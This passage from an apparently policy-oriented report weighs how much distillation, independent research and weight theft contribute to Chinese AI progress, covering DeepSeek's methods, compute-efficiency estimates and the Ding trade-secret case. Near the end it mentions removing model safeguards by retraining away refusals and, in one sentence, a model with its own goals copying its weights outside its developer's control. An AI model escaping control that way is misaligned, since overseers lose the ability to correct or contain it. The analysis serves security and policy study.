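*On Kimi K3* concludes that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3's improvement but does not come close to explaining all of it. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open model, so much of the improvement could be expected from its size alone. Its preliminary ECI score also lay exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models, so there was no sudden jump to attribute to Fable 5's answers. However, the trend line cannot show how much distillation has contributed over the years, because the earlier models may also have benefited from it.

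### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Xu writes that a student model can never be more capable than its teacher, though he adds that the people who build it can take it further. This limit roughly holds for pure imitation, since the loss in supervised fine-tuning is lowest when the student gives the same probabilities as the teacher. But a developer who can check the teacher's answers can keep only the correct solutions, so the student learns from examples that are better than the teacher's usual work. R1, for example, solved 79.8% of the AIME problems with one attempt at each, but with 64 attempts it found a correct answer to 90.0% of them at least once. The developer can also combine teachers that are strong in different fields, and afterwards use reinforcement learning, where the reward depends on solving the problem rather than matching a teacher.

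Lambert believes a student model has passed its teacher. For a time, Claude Sonnet was Anthropic's best model, ahead of the larger Opus, and he attributes much of this to good distillation from internal versions of Opus. He is inferring this from outside Anthropic, which had advantages that no API customer has. None of R1's students in the table passed R1, but they were all much smaller, and DeepSeek deliberately gave them no reinforcement learning.

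A Chinese model can surpass its teacher and still trail the American developer's best model, because collecting the data and training the student take time and the developer will usually have a newer model by then. Selecting the teacher's correct answers also yields no training data for problems the teacher never solves, which for R1 were the remaining 10% of the AIME problems. For those, a follower has to rely on its own reinforcement learning and research. DeepSeek concluded from its experiments that distillation is economical and effective, but that progress beyond the present limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A follower that relied mainly on distillation could shorten its lag, but it would have less to learn from as it caught up.

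### The experiment that would settle it

A developer could measure the effect of distillation directly by training the same model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without, and comparing the results. CNAS describes this experiment but says no outside analyst can run it, because it requires the Chinese developer's base model, its private training data and the distilled data, which is spread across several American providers. The training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at full scale, and CNAS cites an Epoch AI projection that the cost will exceed $1 billion by 2027.

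Outsiders could save most of that money by starting from a base model that a Chinese company has published and repeating only the post-training, where distilled data probably matter most. They would still lack the data, and they would have to decide whether the model trained without distilled examples should get nothing in their place or the best available replacement. The two versions of the experiment could produce very different results. Chinese developers could run either version, and may well have run small ones when deciding what to train on, but they have little reason to publish a result that would help their accusers. Even a published result might soon be out of date because, as CNAS notes, the value of an American model as a grader probably differs between problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve and problems that take 10 million.

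Finished models provide limited evidence of how much distillation contributed to them. Some analysts compare the words and phrases that different models overuse, and Epoch AI mentions one such comparison that seems to show DeepSeek switching from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Such a comparison may show which model was distilled, but not how much the new model improved as a result. Test scores are ambiguous too. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and software engineering than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Distillation could produce this pattern, but so could a decision to spend scarce resources on skills that customers will pay for.

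The restrictions on distillation may eventually provide some evidence of how much it contributes. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates China's home-grown capabilities from those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and everyday help from American models. It singles out distillation because the effect is plausibly significant and American companies could do something about it. If providers stopped distillation, China's lag should grow by roughly the amount that distillation had been contributing, less whatever Chinese developers found to replace it. But the United States tightened its rules on overseas computing in the same months that providers were closing off access to their models, so it will be hard to tell which caused any change.

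## What efficiency gains and independent research contribute

A follower has to use better methods or more compute to make up for what it cannot learn from another model's answers. Premise 2 of the substitution argument is that independent research closes most of this gap. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have devised important methods of their own, but their models also rely on methods developed elsewhere.

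### Where a follower's methods come from

A developer can discover a method itself, read about it in published work, learn it from a rival's former staff or the rival's product, or steal the documents that describe it. Only discovery is fully independent. DeepSeek's V4 combines the company's own methods with published ones. DeepSeek designed the model's attention mechanism, but Google researchers published the underlying Transformer architecture in 2017. DeepSeek adjusted the model's weights during training with Muon, an algorithm published by outside researchers in 2024.

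Rivals can learn a lot from a product even if its maker explains very little, because it proves that something is possible. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80% on a standard measure, against AlphaFold 2's 90%, and may have needed only half the compute. Similarly, several developers built reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute, and Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic did so in about two weeks. DeepSeek had to work out for itself how to train its reasoning model, R1, but it already knew from o1 that the effort could succeed.

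Stolen trade secrets are the hardest of the four to count as research. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, uploaded confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. One count is more than 500 files and another is more than 1,000. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files described Google's AI chips, networking hardware, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. They did not include a model's weights. Ding meanwhile discussed a senior post with one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document as saying of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

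In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison for stealing trade secrets. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

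Weight security alone would not have stopped him. Engineers read and edit design documents every day, so a company cannot restrict access to them as tightly as it can to a finished model. The documents are also small. Even at 20 kilobytes a page, the more than 2,000 pages that prosecutors showed the jury would take 40 seconds to send over a one-megabyte-per-second connection, while a terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days. Limits on outgoing data therefore make weights hard to steal but do almost nothing to protect documents. Closer monitoring of employees would help protect both.

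### What DeepSeek's methods save

DeepSeek's reputation for efficiency rests mainly on four methods, which save different things. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) saves memory when a model runs. A Transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating the same calculations, it stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token, called a key and a value. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the text and can fill a chip's memory. With MLA, the model compresses what it knows about a token, *h*, into a much shorter list, *c*, and rebuilds the keys and values from that:

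*c* = *W*(down) × *h*, key = *W*(key) × *c*, value = *W*(value) × *c*,

where each *W* is a table of learned weights. The model stores only *c* and a short list that records the token's position. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on running DeepSeek's models on Huawei's chips, puts the saving at up to 93.3% of the cache, so the same memory could hold about fifteen times as much text. This helps with serving customers, but also with reinforcement learning, where, as Lambert notes on Interconnects, generating the model's attempts takes most of the compute.

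Sparse mixture-of-experts layers reduce computation by sending each token to only a few of the many small networks, called experts, in each layer. DeepSeek's V3 has 256 specialised experts per layer and uses eight for each token, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights are active at a time. Training compute is about six times the number of active weights multiplied by the number of training tokens, so training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using every weight for every token would have taken eighteen times as many, but that overstates the benefit because a model that used all its weights would presumably perform better.

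DeepSeek improved mixture-of-experts layers, which Google had used years earlier. If the model sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek instead slightly raises or lowers each expert's score when the model chooses between experts, and adjusts the amount after every training step based on how many tokens the expert received.

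Low-precision training saves time and memory. DeepSeek stored most of the numbers in V3's main calculations in 8 bits rather than the usual 16, which in theory doubles the speed. But a few unusually large numbers can stretch the scale so far that the small ones lose their detail, so DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision, so the actual gain in speed must have been less than double. In tests on two smaller models, the training loss differed by less than 0.25% from that of ordinary training.

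Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) makes reinforcement learning cheaper. A reward means little without some idea of what to expect, because solving an easy problem is no great achievement. The standard approach trains a second model, often as large as the first, to predict the reward. In GRPO the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt's reward *rᵢ* becomes a score relative to the group:

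*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − average of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*).

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. The developer no longer needs the second model, but has to spend compute on several attempts at every problem. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning rather than to copying American companies.

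DeepSeek also had to work around the limits of its chips. It trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections to comply with American export rules. Because V3's experts sit on different machines, sending data between them would have taken about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work so that the chips send most of the data while they calculate. They also limited each token to experts on at most four machines, because the links between machines carried less than a third as much data as the links within a machine.

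Later work has concentrated on long texts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two new forms of attention. One merges the cached entries of neighbouring tokens and uses only the most relevant merged entries. The other merges many more tokens into each entry and uses all the entries. On a million-token text, V4 Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed, despite having more active weights. Handling long texts matters for reasoning and for long practical tasks, where Chinese models have been weakest.

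V4 also stores its experts' weights in 4 bits. This saves memory but doesn't reduce computation on existing chips, though DeepSeek expects it to make future chips up to a third more efficient. Another change widens the main channel that carries information from layer to layer. Earlier designs of this kind often made large training runs unstable. To prevent this, DeepSeek constrained the mixing between parts of the channel so that it cannot amplify the signal.

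Some of V4's improvement came from more compute. V4 Pro has 49 billion active weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, using about three times as much training compute as V3. The smaller V4 Flash is better evidence of efficiency. With 13 billion active weights and 32 trillion training tokens, it used about a quarter less compute than V3, yet before post-training it beat V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's internal benchmarks. Still, the report estimates that V4 Pro's reasoning trails the frontier by about three to six months.

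### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's most famous number is the cost of training V3, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calculates by multiplying the chip-hours used by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
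| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate that a model with V3's dimensions should take about 2.5 million chip-hours to train. Its dollar estimate was lower, at $2.9 million, because it assumed a lower price per chip-hour. It concluded that V3's architecture follows the usual relationship between size, data and compute. V3 was cheap to train largely because so few of its weights are active at once.

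But the $5.6 million covers only the final training of one model. DeepSeek said that it excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and is based on the price of renting the 2,048 chips, not buying them. The experiments were probably a large expense. Epoch AI finds that they take most of AI companies' compute spending, and that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on them than on final training runs. If DeepSeek does the same, the $5.6 million is less than half of what V3 cost in compute alone.

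The NSA, CISA and FBI say the figure is also misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. If they mean the price DeepSeek paid, the omitted amount is probably small. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of GPT-4o output. Epoch AI estimates that the models distilled from R1 were trained on about 4 billion tokens. At OpenAI's price, a dataset of that size would have cost about $40,000, or 0.7% of the published total. Even a hundred billion tokens would have cost $1 million. The agencies' objection makes more sense if "true cost" means what OpenAI spent to build a model that could produce such data, which no customer pays in full.

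American companies rarely publish equivalent figures, so the comparison with them also needs care. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, including V3, and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as many. Methods improve every year, so any competent developer who started later would have achieved some of that reduction.

### How fast the required compute falls

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a given level of capability requires each year. If the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years

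compute needed = original compute / *gᵗ*.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the standard study, puts *g* at about 3, based on models from 2012 to 2023, and covers only pre-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates of 3 to 4, one of them a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, also from a 2024 study.

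Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, obtained a higher figure with the statistical method behind the ECI. They assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*,

where *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* the quality of the developer's methods and data. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. They then calculated *b* for other models and measured how fast it rose at the frontier. On average *k* was 0.168 and *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which gives *g* = exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

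The result depends heavily on which of Meta's models are used to estimate *k*. Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. The method also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, puts *g* between 16 and 60. It covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and fits a line to the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. This is closer to the situation of a follower, who wants to reach a level that someone else has already reached. But it probably overstates the gain, because newer models are more likely to have trained on material that resembles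 the benchmarks, and reasoning models achieve some of their scores by using more compute to answer each question.

The estimates also differ in what they count as an algorithm. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of the improvement may come from better data, and that changing the statistical assumptions could move some estimates by almost a factor of ten. This matters for premise 2 because Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation, but MIRI's line may well include models that are efficient partly because they were trained on another model's answers. Anyone who uses MIRI's rate to show what independent research can do may be counting distillation twice.

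### How long a tenfold gap lasts

These rates imply very different waiting times. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, roughly the gap that Epoch AI estimates. It can reach the leader's present level once methods have improved tenfold, which takes

months = 12 × ln 10 / ln *g*.

The table gives results for a follower whose compute stays fixed and for two more realistic cases in which it grows. In the first, the follower's budget is fixed but buys more compute each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. In the second, shown in the last column, the follower's compute grows fivefold each year, the rate that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for compute used to train the largest models.

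| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fixed compute | Fixed budget, cheaper computing | Compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 20 months | 10 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 13 months | 8 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 6 months | 5 months |

Most recent measurements put the actual lag at four to eight months. Only the highest rate fits that lag if the follower's compute is fixed, but any rate of 6 or higher fits if the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's. In the second case, the compute gap remains tenfold and the lag stays constant, which is roughly what Epoch AI has observed.

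The calculation assumes that the follower learns every new method immediately and can start training right away, so the real wait should be longer. It also applies the tenfold difference between companies' total compute to a single training run, although a follower could put a larger share of its chips into one model.

Most importantly, it leaves out distillation. If distillation narrowed the tenfold gap to 2.5-fold, methods that improved fivefold a year would close the rest in about seven months, even with fixed compute. The observed lag could therefore result from rapid progress in methods and little benefit from distillation, or from slower progress and a large benefit, so the lag alone is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

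These rates also don't measure independence, because they would be the same whether a follower had discovered its methods or read about them in other people's papers. The comparison between V3 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released seven months earlier, is slightly more informative. DeepSeek reported similar scores for the two models, and Epoch AI's guess of ten times more compute for o1 assumes that OpenAI built it from GPT-4o. Over seven months, a rate of 3 would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 2, a rate of 16 by a factor of 5, and a rate of 60 by a factor of 11. DeepSeek therefore did much better than a typical follower if either of the lower rates is right, and about as well if the highest is. The guess about o1 is too uncertain to show which of these is true.

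### Why efficiency need not close the gap

Like distillation, a new method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. This is Epoch AI's main objection to the idea that Chinese developers can reach the frontier through innovation. If both sides use the same improvement, the leader still has ten times as much compute.

The equation used by Ho and colleagues shows how demanding this condition is. If the two developers have equally good methods, *b* is the same for both, and the leader's advantage in capability is

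*k* × ln 10 = 0.168 × 2.30 = 0.39.

The frontier rises by about 0.55 on the same scale each year, so this advantage equals a little over eight months of frontier progress. To eliminate it, the follower would need methods better than the leader's by 0.39, or more than fifteen months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate. A follower that is as inventive as the leader can therefore stay close but not catch up.

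In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, which benefits rich developers too. A capability that only the largest developer can reach today will spread to smaller ones, but by then the largest will usually have reached new capabilities.

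The leader's advantage shrinks if performance has a ceiling, as with programs that read handwritten digits, which were already over 99% accurate in the early 2000s. A follower can therefore catch up completely on tasks near that ceiling. But Pilz and colleagues point out that a small advantage may be decisive where one side's gain is the other's loss, as in financial trading. The same may be true of some contests between attackers and defenders in computer security.

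Methods also spread unequally. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. DeepSeek has published MLA, GRPO and other methods. American developers can therefore adopt DeepSeek's discoveries, while DeepSeek has to rediscover, infer or otherwise obtain the ones American developers keep secret. Staff also move in both directions. Epoch AI adds that a follower who understood a rival's method on the day of release might still need three months for a new training run, during which the rival would keep improving.

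### Scarcity and chip controls

The best argument that Chinese developers could be more inventive than their rivals is that a shortage of chips forces them to be. A company with few chips gains more from saving compute, and it loses less when a risky idea fails because its training runs are smaller. A company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one run has good reason to use methods it trusts. Epoch AI accepts this argument and regards MLA and GRPO as signs of excellent judgement about what to research. Fedasiuk also cites Moonshot's work on "swarms" of cooperating AI agents, and concludes that an end to distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

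However, necessity does not make up for all the disadvantages of having less compute. Researchers need chips to test whether an idea still works at a larger scale, and some ideas, including the Transformer, save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Money also attracts talent, and Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic but between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. It notes that Google and OpenAI, which both had plenty of compute, produced the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. Lambert thinks Chinese developers are probably slightly more efficient out of necessity, but he calls the idea that they are substantially more efficient misleading. He also praises their infrastructure for reinforcement learning.

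Lambert's view fits DeepSeek's record best. DeepSeek's methods are real advances, but some of them mainly compensated for weaker chips. For example, DeepSeek hid the delays caused by the H800's slow connections, which recovered time that a developer with better chips would never have lost. MLA and GRPO are more general, but American developers can use them too. Independent research is therefore a good part of the reason Chinese developers trail by months rather than years, but it has not given them the lasting advantage in methods that they would need to offset a tenfold difference in compute.

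American chip controls give Chinese developers a stronger reason to look for efficiency gains, but leave them fewer chips for experiments, training and reinforcement learning. How long the controls delay a follower depends on how fast methods improve. If the controls doubled the gap in compute from tenfold to twentyfold, a follower with fixed compute would need almost eight more months to reach a given level if methods improved threefold a year, but only two more if methods improved sixtyfold a year.

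The gap may well grow, because American companies are building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars, while Chinese developers have to rely on less advanced domestic chips, hardware they already own, and chips they can smuggle in or rent abroad. Epoch AI therefore thinks the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer term, when China may produce more good chips of its own. It also expects AI systems to do more of the research on AI. A developer with more chips could then run more of these systems and find better methods sooner, so its lead in capability could grow even if its lead in compute did not.

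## What stolen weights give that the substitutes do not

A company with a tenth of the leader's compute will struggle to train a frontier model, but it may have enough chips to run one. Stealing the weights would let it skip training. Premise 3 of the substitution argument is that distillation and independent research give a follower about as much as theft would, and about as soon.

RAND concentrates on weights for two reasons. First, a thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. Training GPT-4 is estimated to have taken the equivalent of thousands of years on a single chip. It reportedly cost $78 million, which at RAND's 2024 estimates would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output, about as much text as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Second, weights are easier to protect than the alternatives. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and much of the training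 data is public or on sale. RAND's focus on weights therefore doesn't prove that they are a developer's most valuable asset.

### The three routes compared

The table shows what a large Chinese developer could expect from each route. The time a thief would need is a guess.

| Point of comparison | Weight theft | Distillation through an API | Independent research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the capability is usable | Probably days or weeks | Weeks or months after the model goes on sale | Usually months after the leader, sometimes over a year |
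| Breadth | Everything the model can do | Mainly the skills that the prompts cover | Whatever the developer's data and compute allow |
| Models not on general sale | Yes | No | Can match the capability later, without access to the model |
| Hidden reasoning and full probabilities | Both | Rarely | Only from the developer's own models |
| Freedom to remove safeguards | Complete | Complete, but in a weaker model | Complete, but in a weaker model |
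| Need for the victim's service | None | Until the distiller has enough data | None |
| Compute | Enough to run the model | Enough to train and run a student | Enough for experiments, training and running the model |
| Risk of discovery | Uncertain, with severe consequences | High, with mild consequences so far | None |

Only theft copies the whole model, including abilities that nobody has noticed yet. A distiller gets only the skills it thought to ask about, and the models distilled from R1 showed that narrow skills transfer more easily than broad knowledge. This difference matters most for rare and difficult skills, such as turning browser flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at that task despite its high composite score, while anyone who stole one of those models would have had the skill immediately.

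Distillation is quicker than developing a model independently. Computer Weekly quotes Anthropic saying it takes "a fraction of the time" and cost. But a distiller has to wait until the model goes on sale, then collect its answers, train a student model on them and test it, whereas a thief only has to get an unfamiliar model running efficiently.

The thief can also read every reasoning trace in full and calculate the probability of every token. API customers usually get neither, unless a provider's defences fail. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes one such failure, a flaw in OpenAI's service that let researchers move reasoning traces between models.

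All three routes make it possible to remove safeguards, because a company that trains its own model, with or without a teacher, decides which requests the model should refuse. Theft makes it possible to do this with the most capable model available. It also keeps the thief's prompts private. CNAS points out that a provider can read a customer's prompts even when a reseller hides who the customer is. An intelligence service planning an attack on American networks would probably not want an American company to read about it.

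A distiller depends on the provider, which may cut off its accounts at any time. So far, Chinese customers have usually regained access. CNAS describes a large market in resold access, much of it routed through servers in Hong Kong and Singapore, and one reseller, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses. Stolen weights keep working without the provider, but they do not improve. A distiller can switch to a new model as soon as it goes on sale, as MiniMax did with Claude, while a thief would have to steal the new weights.

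Distillation can also use less of a company's own compute than theft. The teacher runs on the provider's chips, which helps a company that has few of its own, while a stolen model runs on the thief's. Whether theft saves compute overall depends on how much the thief would otherwise have used for training and how heavily it uses the stolen model.

Distillers who were discovered have faced minor consequences so far, mainly closed accounts, public accusations and the threat of sanctions. A government that stole weights would risk more. Dave Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post he describes as hastily written, argues that states are unlikely to publish a stolen model because exposure would harm them diplomatically. If the thief published the model or sold access to it, the developer could easily recognise it, for example by testing a secret phrase it had trained the model to respond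 to. Private use would be much harder to detect.

### What the weights leave out

Weights reveal little about how to repeat the training that produced them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can expose some of the methods behind a model, and Banerjee thinks they reveal the architecture "but not much else". He adds, however, that a thief might be able to extract research secrets by questioning the model if its developer had trained it on internal documents, though a reader of his post doubted that current models contain such information. Banerjee also suspects that anyone able to steal the weights would already have taken many of the secrets by other means.

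The training recipe may be worth more than the model in the long run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that made language models much more useful as assistants. A rival that learned it before publication could have improved every language model it trained afterwards. But a recipe only helps rivals with the compute, data and engineers to train models, whereas a stolen model is useful to a much wider range of thieves.

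The weights do not include the reinforcement learning environments the model trained in, or the training data in a form a thief could easily reuse. They also come without chips. In its essay on American leadership in AI, Anthropic calls access to chips the most important ingredient for developing AI. Chips also determine how many people can use a finished model. Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks OpenAI's hardware and economies of scale. The state might do so briefly if the model were new to the market, but he expects the developer would then release its own best model and undercut the thief.

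Above all, theft does not provide the next model. A thief can continue training the stolen model without paying for pre-training, but further progress depends on the thief's own compute, data and methods. The frontier has been rising by about 14 ECI points a year, so an unimproved copy of the best model would be about 7 points behind after six months. By then, a developer that was six months behind the frontier would have built an equally good model itself.

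### A model already on sale

How long a theft remains useful depends on when the follower would have reached the same level without it. Let *L* be the lag between the two companies' public releases, *w* the time the leader uses a model internally before release, and *v* the time the follower does the same with its own. A thief who copies the model as soon as the leader can use it gains a head start of

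*H* = *L* + *w* − *v*.

Suppose *L* is six months and *v* is one month. If the theft happens on release day, the internal period *w* has already passed and the head start is five months. During those months the follower could also buy access through a reseller, use the model for ordinary work and distil it. Theft would add the uses that the provider forbids, privacy, the hidden traces and the skills that distillation misses. These may be worth little to a company that wants to sell a coding assistant but a great deal to an intelligence service that wants to find flaws in an enemy's software.

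Banerjee makes a similar argument about price. He thinks another state might pay $100 million or more for stolen weights, but doubts they would be worth that if openly released models are only "a couple months behind the frontier". His reasoning is sound, but the lag is four to eight months by most measurements. He also assumes that only countries racing to build very advanced AI would buy a stolen model, and such countries are likely to have good models already.

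The argument is weaker for misuse. A criminal or terrorist group can already download an open-weight model and train away its refusals, so stealing a newer model gives it only the difference in capability between the two. But if that difference includes a dangerous skill, getting it even a few months earlier could matter, because defenders might need that time to prepare.

Some motives on Banerjee's list have nothing to do with keeping up. An activist who believes all models should be open might publish one, giving it to every follower at once, including those that could never have distilled it. A model that had developed its own goals might copy its weights to computers outside its developer's control. Either event could still do harm even though Chinese companies can build similar models.

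### A model that outsiders cannot query

If the developer in the example had used its model internally for four months before release, a thief who copied it at the start would have a head start of nine months instead of five. During the first four months, nobody outside the company could distill the model because they couldn't prompt it, so independent research would be the only substitute for theft.

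Banerjee sees "decent value" in stealing an unreleased model if it greatly speeds up AI research. Suppose that using the stolen model makes the thief's research *m*(stolen) times as fast as it would be without AI, while the best model the thief could otherwise use would make it *m*(own) times as fast. If both rates stay constant,

extra research = (*m*(stolen) − *m*(own)) × *H*.

Banerjee imagines a future model that makes research five times as fast. If the thief's own model already doubled the thief's research speed, a nine-month head start with the stolen model would add 27 months of research at the ordinary pace, more than making up for the original lag. But the thief might have too few chips to run many copies of the stolen model or test their ideas. If it only tripled the thief's research speed as a result, the gain would fall to nine months. The gain would be smaller still if the thief's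 own models improved during those nine months, as they probably would. CNAS reports that MiniMax already claims one of its models helped with its own training.

This benefit mostly disappears if the model is on sale, because a follower can use the same model as a research assistant through a reseller. Stealing the weights then adds only unlimited use in place of rented use. Banerjee's exception is therefore consistent with his general view that stolen weights have little value.

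Claude Mythos Preview is a real example between these two cases. In 2026 Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. A Chinese developer could not simply query it through a reseller, as it could with models on general sale, and would have had to misuse a selected customer's access to distil it. CNAS named Mythos among the American models whose cyber skills would make intrusions by Chinese hacking groups faster and harder to detect. While access remained restricted, a follower could hope to obtain those skills only through theft, such misuse or its own research.

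Restrictions of this kind may not last. *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that the United States also imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but lifted them after the company added safeguards. If American agencies are right that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5's answers to train Kimi K3, distillers may start distilling a model within weeks of gaining access to it.

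### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known account of what weight theft might achieve, is a fictional scenario in which an American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind. China's leaders debate whether to steal OpenBrain's current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one, because OpenBrain will improve its security after a theft and they think they may have only one chance.

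In AI 2027, China waits for OpenBrain's next model, Agent-2, which can triple the speed of the company's research into better methods and which OpenBrain decides not to release. China steals it in February 2027. The Americans notice almost immediately, launch cyberattacks against DeepCent and add military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. By August DeepCent has deployed Agent-2 and trained it further, but it progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. It is two months behind and will have to train its own models from then on.

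DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain appears to have fallen from six months to two, but the gap in research has grown. In mid-2026, AI makes OpenBrain's research about 1.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be, so a six-month lag equals at most nine months of ordinary progress. OpenBrain's research runs at ten times the ordinary speed in June 2027 and 25 times in August, so a two-month lag equals between 20 and 50 months of ordinary progress. The theft helps DeepCent keep up for a while, but it cannot make up for DeepCent's shortage of chips.

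Russia does worse in the scenario. Its spies regularly steal American research secrets, but these are not very useful because Russia has no major AI project of its own. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, another scenario, China also steals Agent-2 when DeepCent is more than six months behind.

The similarity between the two scenarios is not independent evidence that such a theft would succeed. Kokotajlo and his co-authors based *AI 2027* on forecasts, expert feedback and about 25 tabletop exercises, but they present it as one possible future and have since pushed back their estimated dates for its main events. The scenario is more useful as an example of Banerjee's exception. Agent-2 is worth stealing because it accelerates research and nobody outside OpenBrain can use it. If OpenBrain had sold access to Agent-2, DeepCent could have obtained some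 of the same help without theft.

### Combining the routes

A follower can combine theft, distillation and research, which the substitution argument treats as alternatives. Someone who holds the weights can distil from them with no limit on queries and no provider watching for suspicious accounts. Generating 400 billion tokens, Lambert's highest estimate for the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, would cost under $2 million at RAND's estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A newer model might cost more to run, but the cost would have to rise a great deal to deter a large company.

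The thief could also use better distillation methods than an API customer. It could train a student on the stolen model's full probability distributions, which is knowledge distillation in the narrow sense, or let the student write its own attempts and have the stolen model score every token. The thief might want a student even though it had the stolen model, because a smaller model would be cheaper to run and could use an architecture that its engineers understood. The student would have only part of the stolen model's ability, but the thief could still use the stolen model for the hardest work.

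Good engineering makes stolen weights more useful too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include methods for running models cheaply among the research insights worth protecting. One common method is to store each weight in fewer bits. A model with a trillion weights occupies two terabytes at 16 bits per weight and half a terabyte at 4 bits. One copy would then fit on as few as seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, instead of 25, though it would need more memory for the text it is processing. The model may lose some accuracy. Other savings, such as DeepSeek's compressed attention, are part of the architecture, so a thief would have to retrain the model to add them.

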